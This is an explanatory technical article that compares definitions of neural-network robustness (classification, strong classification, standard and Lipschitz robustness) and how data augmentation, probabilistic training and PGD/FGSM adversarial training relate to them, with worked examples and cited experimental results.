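# Definitions of Robustness in Neural Networks: Data Augmentation, Adversarial Training and Lipschitz Training Compared

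## What does it mean for a neural network to be robust?

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a trained system to keep giving the right output, or nearly the same output, when its input changes slightly. The term is most often used for neural networks that classify images. A network that reads handwritten digits should still read a 7 as a 7 when the picture is slightly brighter or has a drop of ink in a corner. Many accurate networks fail at this, which can be harmful. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the examples of a car's camera that misses a slightly vandalized stop sign and a malware detector that clears a malicious program after a minor edit.

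Engineers mostly train for robustness in one of three ways. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. Adversarial training searches around each example for the small alteration that most increases the network's error, and trains on that. Lipschitz training limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. All three share the loose aim that small changes to the input should not disrupt the output. Testing a network against that aim requires definitions of "small" and "disrupt", and the definitions in use differ.

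### Scores, classes and boundaries

A neural network is a function f from one list of numbers to another. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The output is a list of ten scores, one per digit. The layers in between multiply by weights, add constants, and apply a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, written argmax f(x).

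The raw scores, or logits, can take any value. Most classifiers pass them through the softmax function, which turns logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, here 1 in logits and 0.42 in probabilities. Doubling all three logits raises the highest probability to 0.87 without changing the predicted class. A definition of robustness that measures the change in output therefore has to specify which output it uses.

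The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The network gives different answers to two inputs on opposite sides of it, however close together they are.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. In the example above, it is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Training uses cross-entropy rather than a count of mistakes because, as Albarghouthi explains, the count jumps from one whole number to the next and has no slope to follow. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

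The same calculation can be done on the input. With the weights held fixed, it gives how fast the loss rises with each pixel, and someone can then change the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss. If this search succeeds, the result is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong.

Two groups discovered such inputs independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated them as a security problem. They followed the gradient of a classifier's score downhill, with a cap on the total change, and found that adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF file almost always got it past a linear detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every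 network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. To look for the cause, they computed an upper limit on how much each layer of a well-known image network can stretch a difference between two inputs. The eight limits they list multiply to roughly 790,000. They noted that a small enough limit rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

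A network should change its answer if an alteration really has turned a 3 into an 8, so not every changed answer is an error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, for linear classifiers, an adversarial example exists when the input lies further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary. The usual solution is to consider only changes that are surely too small to alter the true class, which requires a way to measure the size of a change.

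### Measuring a small change

Two measures dominate the literature, both of them norms, that is, rules that give a list of numbers a length. For a list of pixel changes z,

‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)  and  ‖z‖∞ = max |zᵢ|

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Between the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the ℓ2 distance is √5, about 2.24, and the ℓ∞ distance is 2.

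The two norms can give very different distances between images. Changing one black pixel to white moves an image a distance of 1 under either norm. But an ℓ∞ limit of 1 lets every pixel take any value, so it also allows the all-black and all-white images, whereas an ℓ2 limit of 1 lets only a few pixels change much. A faint shift of 0.1 in all 784 pixels is a tenth as large as the one-pixel change under ℓ∞ (0.1) but nearly three times as large under ℓ2 (2.8).

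The ε-ball around an input x̂ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x̂. It is an ordinary ball under ℓ2 and a box under ℓ∞. Neither shape suits every problem. In the PDF experiment, an attacker could add keywords but could hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so Biggio and colleagues measured distance by the number of keywords added and allowed no removals.

### Four definitions

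A norm and an ε define "small", but "upset" can still mean several things. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four of these meanings and matches each to a way of training. Below, f is the network, x̂ is an input from the dataset and y is its true class.

Classification robustness (CR) is the plainest:

CR(ε): for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, argmax f(x) = y

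A neural network is robust around an input if it assigns the correct class to every input in the ε-ball centred there. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the class stay the same as at the centre, so a network can be robust in this sense and wrong throughout the ball. Vehicle is a language in which engineers write properties for a program to prove. Its tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* restricts the ball to valid images, in which every pixel is between 0 and 1.

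Strong classification robustness (SCR) replaces the contest between classes with a threshold η:

SCR(ε, η): for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, f_y(x) > η

Strong classification robustness (SCR) requires every input in the ε-ball to give the true class a score above η. Classification robustness (CR) relies on argmax, which has no useful gradient, so nobody can train on it directly with a constraint loss, a penalty that measures how far a network violates a stated property. SCR uses a score threshold instead, which does provide a gradient. Casadio and colleagues took SCR from DL2, a system that translates logical formulas into such penalties, where η was set at 0.52. If the scores are probabilities, a true class above 0.52 must have the highest score, because it has more than half the total probability. The threshold doesn't guarantee this for raw scores, because another class could score 50.

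Standard robustness (SR) drops the class altogether:

SR(ε, δ): for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

The network's output at every input in the ε-ball must be within δ of its output at x̂, whether or not that output is correct. The definition does not use the label y. How strict a given δ is depends on the scale of the output. Casadio and colleagues used δ = 10 in their experiments, on raw scores they confined to the range from −100 to 100. The same δ would impose no constraint on softmax probabilities, since no probability can change by more than 1.

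Lipschitz robustness (LR) makes the allowance proportional to the distance:

LR(ε, L): for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖

LR requires that, for every input in the ε-ball, the output changes by at most L times the input's distance from the centre, x̂. An input a tenth as far from x̂ may change the output only a tenth as much, whereas SR allows a change of up to δ for every input in the ball, even one right next to x̂. LR is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who wrote down an inequality of this type in 1864. It compares each input only with x̂, while a network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, including those outside the ball. Both concern only the network's scores. Predicted labels jump at the decision boundary, so, as Brau and colleagues note, a classifier that predicts more than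 one label cannot be Lipschitz in its labels.

In the scheme of Casadio and colleagues, data augmentation aims at classification robustness (CR), adversarial training at standard robustness (SR), and Lipschitz training at Lipschitz robustness (LR). Training with a constraint loss aims at strong classification robustness (SCR), SR or LR, depending on which constraint the engineer chooses. Training doesn't guarantee any of these properties, because each must hold for every input in a ball and a training run can visit only some of them. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, express the difference between two of the methods mathematically. Adversarial training minimises the maximum loss over the permitted changes, while data augmentation replaces that maximum with an average over random changes.

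### One score and 784 inputs

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how far apart an average and a maximum can be. Its single score, f(x) = w·x, is the sum of 784 pixel values, each multiplied by its own weight of either +0.02 or −0.02. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. This is equivalent to a two-class network whose score for B is always zero, so the margin is the size of f(x). Suppose an image of class A has f(x) = 1 and each pixel can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, which gives the ε-ball for ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞.

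Suppose first that we change each pixel by an independent random amount, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Each change has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, about 0.058. After multiplication by the weights, the 784 contributions are as often positive as negative and mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number: 0.058 × 0.02 × √784 ≈ 0.032. The score typically varies between about 0.97 and 1.03. To change the class, the noise would have to lower the score by 31 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random quantities, puts the probability of that below 1 in 10⁶⁹, so the classifier would appear safe in tests with random noise.

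An adversary can instead choose the changes, lowering every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raising every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score, so none cancel out, and the score falls by 0.1 × 0.02 × 784 = 1.57, from 1 to −0.57. The class flips, although no pixel has moved further than the random noise could have moved it.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation for adversarial examples in general. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by up to ε·m·n, which grows in proportion to n even if ε stays the same. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave in a largely linear way. They tested the idea on a linear model, a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on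 clean images and 99% after each pixel was shifted by 0.25 against the sign of its weight.

The same gap appears in networks with hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on half of the MNIST training images and measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Adversarial distortion averaging 0.062 raised the network's error on test images to 100%, while random Gaussian noise of 0.06 raised it only from 2% to 2.2%.

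For linear classifiers, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) quantifies this gap by comparing the smallest adversarial change that flips the class with the amount of random noise that flips it with some small fixed probability. Under ℓ∞, the ratio of the noise to the adversarial change is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constant factors, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For the 784 equal-sized weights, this is 15.68/0.56 = 28, the square root of the number of inputs. Noise 28 times as strong as the smallest adversarial change would range over ±1.79 per pixel, more than the whole span from black to white, but would flip the class only about 4% of the time. The paper also extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input, and confirms its predictions on deep image networks.

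The gap between random noise and an attack depends on the classifier's weights as well as on the dimension. If a classifier puts all its weight on one pixel, ‖w‖₁ equals ‖w‖₂ and random noise is about as dangerous as an attack. An attacker also does not need full control of the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the intermediate case, in which the attacker can choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The smallest damaging ℓ2 change is then √(d/m) times as large as for an unrestricted attack, a factor of only 10 when the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions.

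The example favours the attacker by ignoring the limits on pixel values. MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or pure white, and a black pixel cannot get darker. If these limits blocked half of the 784 harmful changes, the score would fall by 0.78 and the network would still choose class A. The Vehicle tutorial's requirement that perturbed images be valid can therefore determine whether a network counts as robust.

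A third way to assess the same score is to measure the most it can change per unit of input distance, which doesn't depend on chance or a fixed ε. For a linear score, this maximum rate, the Lipschitz constant, can be computed exactly and is the same everywhere. It is ‖w‖₂ = 0.02 × √784 = 0.56 under ℓ2 and ‖w‖₁ = 0.02 × 784 = 15.68 under ℓ∞. The score must lose its full margin of 1 before the class can change, so the class cannot change within a distance of 1/0.56 = 1.79 under ℓ2 or 1/15.68 = 0.064 under ℓ∞.

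The two radii differ greatly in size, but they describe the same altered image, in which each of the 784 pixels has moved by 0.064 against the sign of its weight. A Lipschitz constant is therefore meaningful only with its norm. With more than two classes, a change can lower the winning score and raise a rival's at the same time, so Brau and colleagues and *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) both divide the margin by √2·L under ℓ2 and by 2L under ℓ∞. The radius equals the distance to the decision boundary in a two-class linear model, but it usually underestimates that distance in a deep network, because L is the steepest slope anywhere and the slope near a particular image may be much gentler.

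This classifier's results differ widely under the four definitions. The table uses the values of η, δ and L that Casadio and colleagues chose for their experiments, plus the classifier's own Lipschitz constant, and does not account for the limits on pixel values. For SCR, the score is the softmax probability of class A, which is 0.73 at the original image.

| Definition | Setting | Holds under ℓ∞ up to |
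|---|---|---|
| CR | none | ε ≈ 0.064 |
| SCR | η = 0.52 | ε ≈ 0.059 |
| SR | δ = 10 | ε ≈ 0.64 |
| LR | L = 10 | no ε at all |
| LR | L = 15.68 | every ε |

At ε = 0.06, the classifier satisfies CR but narrowly fails SCR, because the worst image in the ball still belongs to class A but with a probability of only 0.515. The classifier's slope is too steep to satisfy LR with L = 10 in a ball of any size. With L = 15.68, it satisfies LR in every ball, including those that contain misclassified images. SR with δ = 10 is the most lenient of the finite limits. The classifier still satisfies it at ε = 0.6, even though the worst image in that ball has a score of −8.4, which gives the correct class a probability of about 1 in 4,500.

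## What does data augmentation make a network robust to?

Data augmentation changes only the training data, so an engineer can add it to almost any training run. The engineer picks a transformation that should not alter the class, such as adding noise or rotating the image. They then set a range, such as at most 0.1 of noise per pixel, and a rule for picking samples from it, usually at random. Every sample keeps the label of the image it came from, and training minimises the average loss over all the images. For example, Casadio and colleagues added two images for each original from the ball of radius 0.1 around it. They drew the two at random in one version and made them with a one-step gradient attack in another.

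With random samples, the quantity that training minimises is

E₍x̂,y₎ E_δ [ ℓ(f(x̂ + δ), y) ]

where E stands for an average, ℓ is the loss and δ is the random change. The inner average seems to call for many samples per image. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, found that one is often enough. Over a large dataset the errors of the single-sample estimates cancel, and most of the total loss comes from a minority of images that noise disrupts often. Training on noisy images therefore costs no more than ordinary training.

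### Noise as a penalty on slope

For small noise, a short calculation shows what this average adds to the ordinary loss. Let ξ be noise with mean zero and variance σ² in every pixel, independent from pixel to pixel, and write ℓ(x) for the loss at x with the label held fixed. Near x̂,

ℓ(x̂ + ξ) ≈ ℓ(x̂) + ξ·∇ℓ(x̂) + ½ ξᵀHξ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of pixels. Averaging over the noise removes the gradient term, because ξ has mean zero. In the last term, the products of noise in different pixels also average to zero, while each squared term averages to σ². The result is

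E[ℓ(x̂ + ξ)] ≈ ℓ(x̂) + (σ²/2) tr H

where tr H, the trace, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Training on noisy images is thus roughly the same as training on clean images with an extra penalty on the curvature of the loss.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, took this further for the squared error, ½ Σₖ (fₖ − tₖ)², where tₖ is the target for output k. The trace then has two parts:

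tr H = Σₖ ‖∇fₖ‖² + Σₖ (fₖ − tₖ) ∇²fₖ

where ∇²fₖ is the sum of the second derivatives of fₖ. The second part can be negative, which would make it a dangerous thing to minimise directly. Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum. A flexible enough network with plenty of data learns to output the average target for each input, up to a correction of order σ², so the errors fₖ − tₖ average to almost nothing. That leaves a penalty of

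(σ²/2) Σₖ ‖∇fₖ(x̂)‖²

averaged over the data. Since ‖∇fₖ‖ is the local slope of output k, noise flattens the network around its training inputs. Lipschitz robustness (LR) also concerns the slope, but LR sets a ceiling on it within each ball, whereas noise training only lowers the average of its square. A few very steep places can remain.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which makes the penalty easier to avoid. In Bishop's version, each output fₖ is a separate probability between 0 and 1, and the penalty divides the squared slope of that probability by fₖ(1 − fₖ). In terms of the logit zₖ behind the probability, the penalty is proportional to fₖ(1 − fₖ)‖∇zₖ‖². The factor fₖ(1 − fₖ) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so a network can shrink the penalty by becoming more confident, without making its logits any flatter. The penalty can also be tiny already. For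 the 784-pixel linear classifier described earlier, random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel raises the average cross-entropy from 0.3133 to 0.3134, while the worst change of that size raises it to 1.02.

### Why a low average leaves room for attacks

Casadio and colleagues match data augmentation with classification robustness (CR). Both compare the network's output with the true class, which standard robustness (SR) does not. But misclassifying even one millionth of the ε-ball violates CR, while barely affecting the average loss that augmentation minimizes.

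In high dimensions such small regions can lie very close to the image. If a flat decision boundary cuts through an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around the image in 784 dimensions, a random point in the ball has typically moved only about ε/28 towards the boundary, because random changes mostly cancel, as in the linear example. If the boundary is a tenth of the way from the centre to the edge, about 0.25% of the ball lies beyond it. If it is halfway to the edge, the share is below 1 in 10⁴², so no training run will ever draw a sample from that region, but an attacker can still reach it by following the gradient.

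The estimate still holds when the boundary is somewhat curved, as real boundaries are. In the subspace experiments of *Robustness of classifiers*, on four image networks, the change needed to flip the class was on average within 10% of the flat-boundary prediction. In one example, random noise had to be about 400 times as large as the adversarial change before the network classified a cauliflower as an artichoke, and noise of that size was plainly visible.

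Wang and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on images with uniform noise of up to about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. On test images with noise in the same range, it classified 92.4% correctly, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. They then attacked both networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the ε-ball after each. Accuracy fell to 0.2% for the noise-trained network and to zero for the other.

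The same geometry makes random sampling an unreliable test of robustness. When Casadio and colleagues tested their networks on random points, SR held 100% of the time and strong classification robustness (SCR) held more than 98% of the time. They considered these figures misleading and left them out of their comparison.

Training on Gaussian noise does not make a network fully robust even to Gaussian noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports how likely networks trained this way are to misclassify noisy versions of each CIFAR test image. Most images had many errors around them, so the remaining failures did not come from only a few hard images.

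### Definitions that fit an average

If augmentation controls an average, a definition built on probability describes its target better than CR does. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed one for a single input. They fix a distribution p of perturbed inputs x′ around x̂ and ask how likely the prediction is to change:

P₍x′∼p₎ [ argmax f(x′) ≠ argmax f(x̂) ]

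For a robust network this probability may be far too small to estimate by plain sampling, so they used a technique for rare events that approaches the failure region in stages. Wang and colleagues then extended the idea to a whole network. They replaced the network's own prediction with the true class, since a network that always gives the same wrong answer never changes its prediction, and averaged over the data:

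E₍x̂,y₎ P₍x′∼p₎ [ argmax f(x′) ≠ y ]

This is the error rate under random perturbation. Replacing the count of errors with a smooth loss gives exactly the augmentation objective at the start of this section. Wang and colleagues call that quantity the statistically robust risk, and noise augmentation minimises it directly.

They defend the definition with the example of medical scanners that add random noise. A network could be adversarially robust on 80% of scans but often wrong under noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is adversarially robust on far fewer scans. This preference is reasonable if nobody is attacking the scanner. However, 95% overall could mean that every scan has a 5% chance of being misread, or that the network always misreads the scans of one patient in twenty.

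Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, separate these two cases by setting a tolerance ρ for each input:

PR(ε, ρ): P_δ [ argmax f(x̂ + δ) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ

Here δ is random within the ball. At ρ = 0.01, an input passes if at least 99% of its ball has the correct class. At ρ = 0 the definition nearly coincides with CR, and ignores only sets of errors so thin that they have probability zero. (An earlier paper uses the same name for something else. For Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, the probability concerns which inputs the network receives, and most of these must be robust.)

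To train for this definition, Robey and colleagues draw several random perturbations of each image and concentrate on the worst fraction ρ of the losses. Their objective is a quantity from finance, the conditional value at risk:

min over α of α + (1/ρ) · E_δ [ max(0, ℓ(f(x̂ + δ), y) − α) ]

Only a fraction ρ of the losses exceed the best α, and the expression equals the average of those losses. When ρ = 1, minimizing this average is ordinary augmentation. As ρ shrinks, the average approaches the maximum loss, which adversarial training tries to minimize. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of test images, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

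| Training | Correct under random noise | Correct on at least 99% of the ball | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Noise augmentation | 91.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
| Worst fraction ρ | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |

Plain augmentation did not improve robustness here, even to random noise, although Wang and colleagues had found a gain of three points. So the benefit depends on details of the training that neither paper isolates. Concentrating on the worst samples improved the result on the 99% criterion by nine points. It gave no protection against PGD, because the worst samples were still chosen from a few random ones.

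Robey and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for tolerating a few errors. For two overlapping clouds of normally distributed data, they compare the error of the best probabilistically robust linear classifier with the lowest error possible on clean data. As the dimension grows, the gap shrinks towards zero for any ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0. The geometry of the ball suggests that this happens because tolerating even a few errors makes the requirement much weaker in high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, a flat boundary can come within about 0.08ε of the image and still leave 99% of the ball on the correct side. For such a classifier, probabilistic robustness at ε with ρ = 0.01 is equivalent to CR at a radius one twelfth as large, though that may be enough against sensor noise.

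Few experiments have tested how best to achieve probabilistic robustness. *PRBench* (2025), which introduced the first benchmark for methods that train for it, notes that earlier evaluations were hard to compare and seldom included adversarial training as a baseline.

### Rotations, weather and AugMix

Norm balls leave out many of the changes that occur in camera images. Rotating a digit by a few degrees can turn black pixels white along its edges, which is a large distance under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, yet the digit remains the same. Augmentation can easily include such changes because it needs only a way to generate samples. The set of permitted inputs becomes {G(x̂, z) : z ∈ Z}, where G is the transformation and z is its setting, such as an angle. The definitions of CR and statistical robustness still apply, with z in place of δ. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, use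 the statistical definition for robustness to natural image damage, measuring it as the average loss over a distribution of corruptions, and call augmentation a dominant way of improving it.

An angle is a single number, so random samples can cover its range far better than they cover a ball in 784 dimensions. But Z may not include the weather a network meets on the road. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, cite earlier findings that networks trained on some kinds of blur can fail on others. Augmentation can fall short even within the training range, as networks trained on shifted images remained sensitive to shifts of a single pixel.

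AugMix, their method, uses variety to stop a network from memorising particular distortions. For each training image it works as follows:

1. Build three chains of operations. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels, at random strengths.
2. Apply each chain to the original image, and blend the three results with random weights that add up to 1.
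3. Blend that mixture with the original, again with a random weight, so that the image does not drift too far.
4. Repeat the process to obtain a second altered image.
5. Compute the network's class probabilities for the original and the two altered images, here p₀, p₁ and p₂.

The loss is then

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three sets of probabilities differ. With M as their average, it is

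JS = ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

where KL(p‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/Mᵢ), which is zero when p and M agree. The label y appears only in the first term, for the original image. The second term penalises any change in the output, right or wrong, which brings it closer to SR than to CR.

Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the network gives class A a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on both altered images. The predicted class stays the same, but JS is 0.054. If the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the predicted class changes, but JS is only 0.0007. AugMix still controls an average over random samples, so it encourages SR in the same loose sense that plain augmentation encourages CR. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 26.9% with ordinary training, 13.1% with AugMix minus the consistency term, and 11.2% with full AugMix,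 so most of the gain came from the varied images.

Data augmentation relies on the transformation preserving the class. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when an operation swaps its colours, a failure known as manifold intrusion. A consistency term does not help here, because it pushes the network to give the same output for two images that appear to show different species.

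### Random or worst-case snow

An engineer can search a set of transformations for its worst member instead of sampling from it at random. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on small images of traffic signs in 14 classes. They used a generator network that had learned to add realistic snow or rain to a clean image, with a code z that controls the result. One method drew z at random, a second drew ten codes and kept the one with the highest loss, and a third ran ten steps of PGD on z. All three used the same classifier and generator, and each result is an average of five training runs.

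In the heaviest snow, the sampling rule made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 76.1% with random codes, 76.2% with the worst of ten and 75.8% with PGD. In the heaviest rain, PGD gave higher accuracy than random codes, at 62.8% against 59.2% after training at the highest of five severity levels and 70.2% against 66.1% after training at level two. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that random sampling needs much less computation and brings no statistically significant drop in performance, but their test of the level-two difference gives p = 0.016.

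The range mattered more than the sampling rule. Training on milder rain improved accuracy in the heaviest rain by about seven points, whether codes were chosen at random or by PGD, while switching from random codes to PGD added about four. A worst-case search over the wrong set of changes did not help. Adversarial training on individual pixels reached 54.0% in the heaviest rain, below the 57.9% of ordinary training. AugMix reached only 29.7%, but the experimenters had replaced its consistency term with ordinary cross-entropy on the altered images, so this result is weak evidence about the full method.

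The gap between random and worst-case sampling was also far smaller here than for pixel noise, where it was the difference between 92.4% and 0.2%. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because the traffic-sign networks were all tested on the same fixed images, with no search for the worst snow. The experiment therefore measures how well each sampling rule prepares a network for ordinary bad weather. It does not show whether any of the networks would satisfy CR over every code the generator accepts.

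## What does adversarial training make a network robust to?

Adversarial training takes a maximum where data augmentation takes an average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in its now usual form:

min over θ of E₍x̂,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x̂ + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change δ. The outer minimum is over the network's weights θ, which training adjusts to lower that loss. If training could bring this loss close to zero around an image, no change within the ε-ball would make the network misclassify that image.

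Computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. In practice, this rules out an exact answer for large networks, so engineers search for a good approximation.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues searched with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they let each pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A training step on a batch of images goes as follows:

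1. Pick a random starting point in each image's ε-ball by adding between −8 and 8 levels to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the ball. Any pixel more than 8 levels from its original value returns to exactly 8 levels away, and all values stay between black and white.
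4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and change the weights to lower the loss.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. A pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103, rise to 105 and 107, and then reach 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The search uses only the sign of each gradient entry because, under ℓ∞, every pixel has its own allowance, and moving one pixel uses up none of the others'.

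The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Training with it needs two gradient computations per weight update, one for the attack and one for the weights. Training with seven-step PGD needs eight, and ordinary training needs one.

Step 5 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which images are worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, since ReLU networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training. They also found that the network must be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for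 every image.

Their larger CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The noise-trained network in the previous section correctly classified only 0.2% under PGD.

### A penalty on the steepest direction

For small ε, the inner maximum has a simple approximation. Near x̂ the loss is roughly ℓ(x̂) + ∇ℓ(x̂)·δ, so the attacker's best choice is the δ that lines up best with the gradient. This gives

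max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x̂ + δ) ≈ ℓ(x̂) + ε ‖∇ℓ(x̂)‖₊

where ‖·‖₊ is the dual norm, the largest value that ∇ℓ·δ can reach when ‖δ‖ is at most 1. Under ℓ2, the best δ points along the gradient, and the dual norm is again ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the best δ moves every pixel by its full allowance, so the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived this result and confirmed in experiments that training on small attacks behaves much like training with the gradient penalty.

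Random noise has no such first-order effect. It adds only the curvature penalty described in the previous section, which shrinks faster than the adversarial penalty as the perturbations get smaller. Halving their size halves the adversarial penalty but quarters the curvature penalty.

For the 784-pixel linear classifier described earlier, the approximation is close when ε is small but too low when ε is larger. The loss on the example image is 0.313, and the absolute entries of the loss gradient add up to 4.22. For ε = 0.01 under ℓ∞, the formula gives a worst loss of 0.355, and the true value is 0.358. For ε = 0.1, it gives 0.735, but the true value is 1.02 because the loss curves upwards.

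The penalty applies to the slope of the loss, whereas Lipschitz robustness (LR) limits the slope of the output. In this classifier, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the output multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, so greater confidence shrinks this penalty as it does the noise penalty. The true maximum is harder to reduce in this way, but it is never available during training.

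### What a lower bound permits

The loss at any input PGD finds in the ball is at most the highest loss in the ball. As Brau and colleagues point out, adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so successful training guarantees nothing about inputs the search missed.

The main reassurance comes from an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients, but accepted that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. The measured robustness of their MNIST network still depended on how thorough the search was. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD, and 89.3%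 under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

A weight update can lower the loss that a search finds either by making the network more robust or by making the search less effective. With a weak search, the second can happen suddenly, a failure that *Fast is better than free* (2020) named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded it in a network they trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

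They traced the failure to a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the true maximum if the gradient is the same throughout the ball. To measure linearity, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This value is 1 for a linear loss, and it fell sharply when robustness collapsed. The loss surface had become so curved that the gradient at the original image no longer pointed towards the harmful inputs.

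*Fast is better than free* recommended starting FGSM from a random point, which delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate, and not because of the randomness itself. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with the random start, when they stopped training early. At ε = 10/255, accuracy fell to zero even with the random start. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients within the ball.

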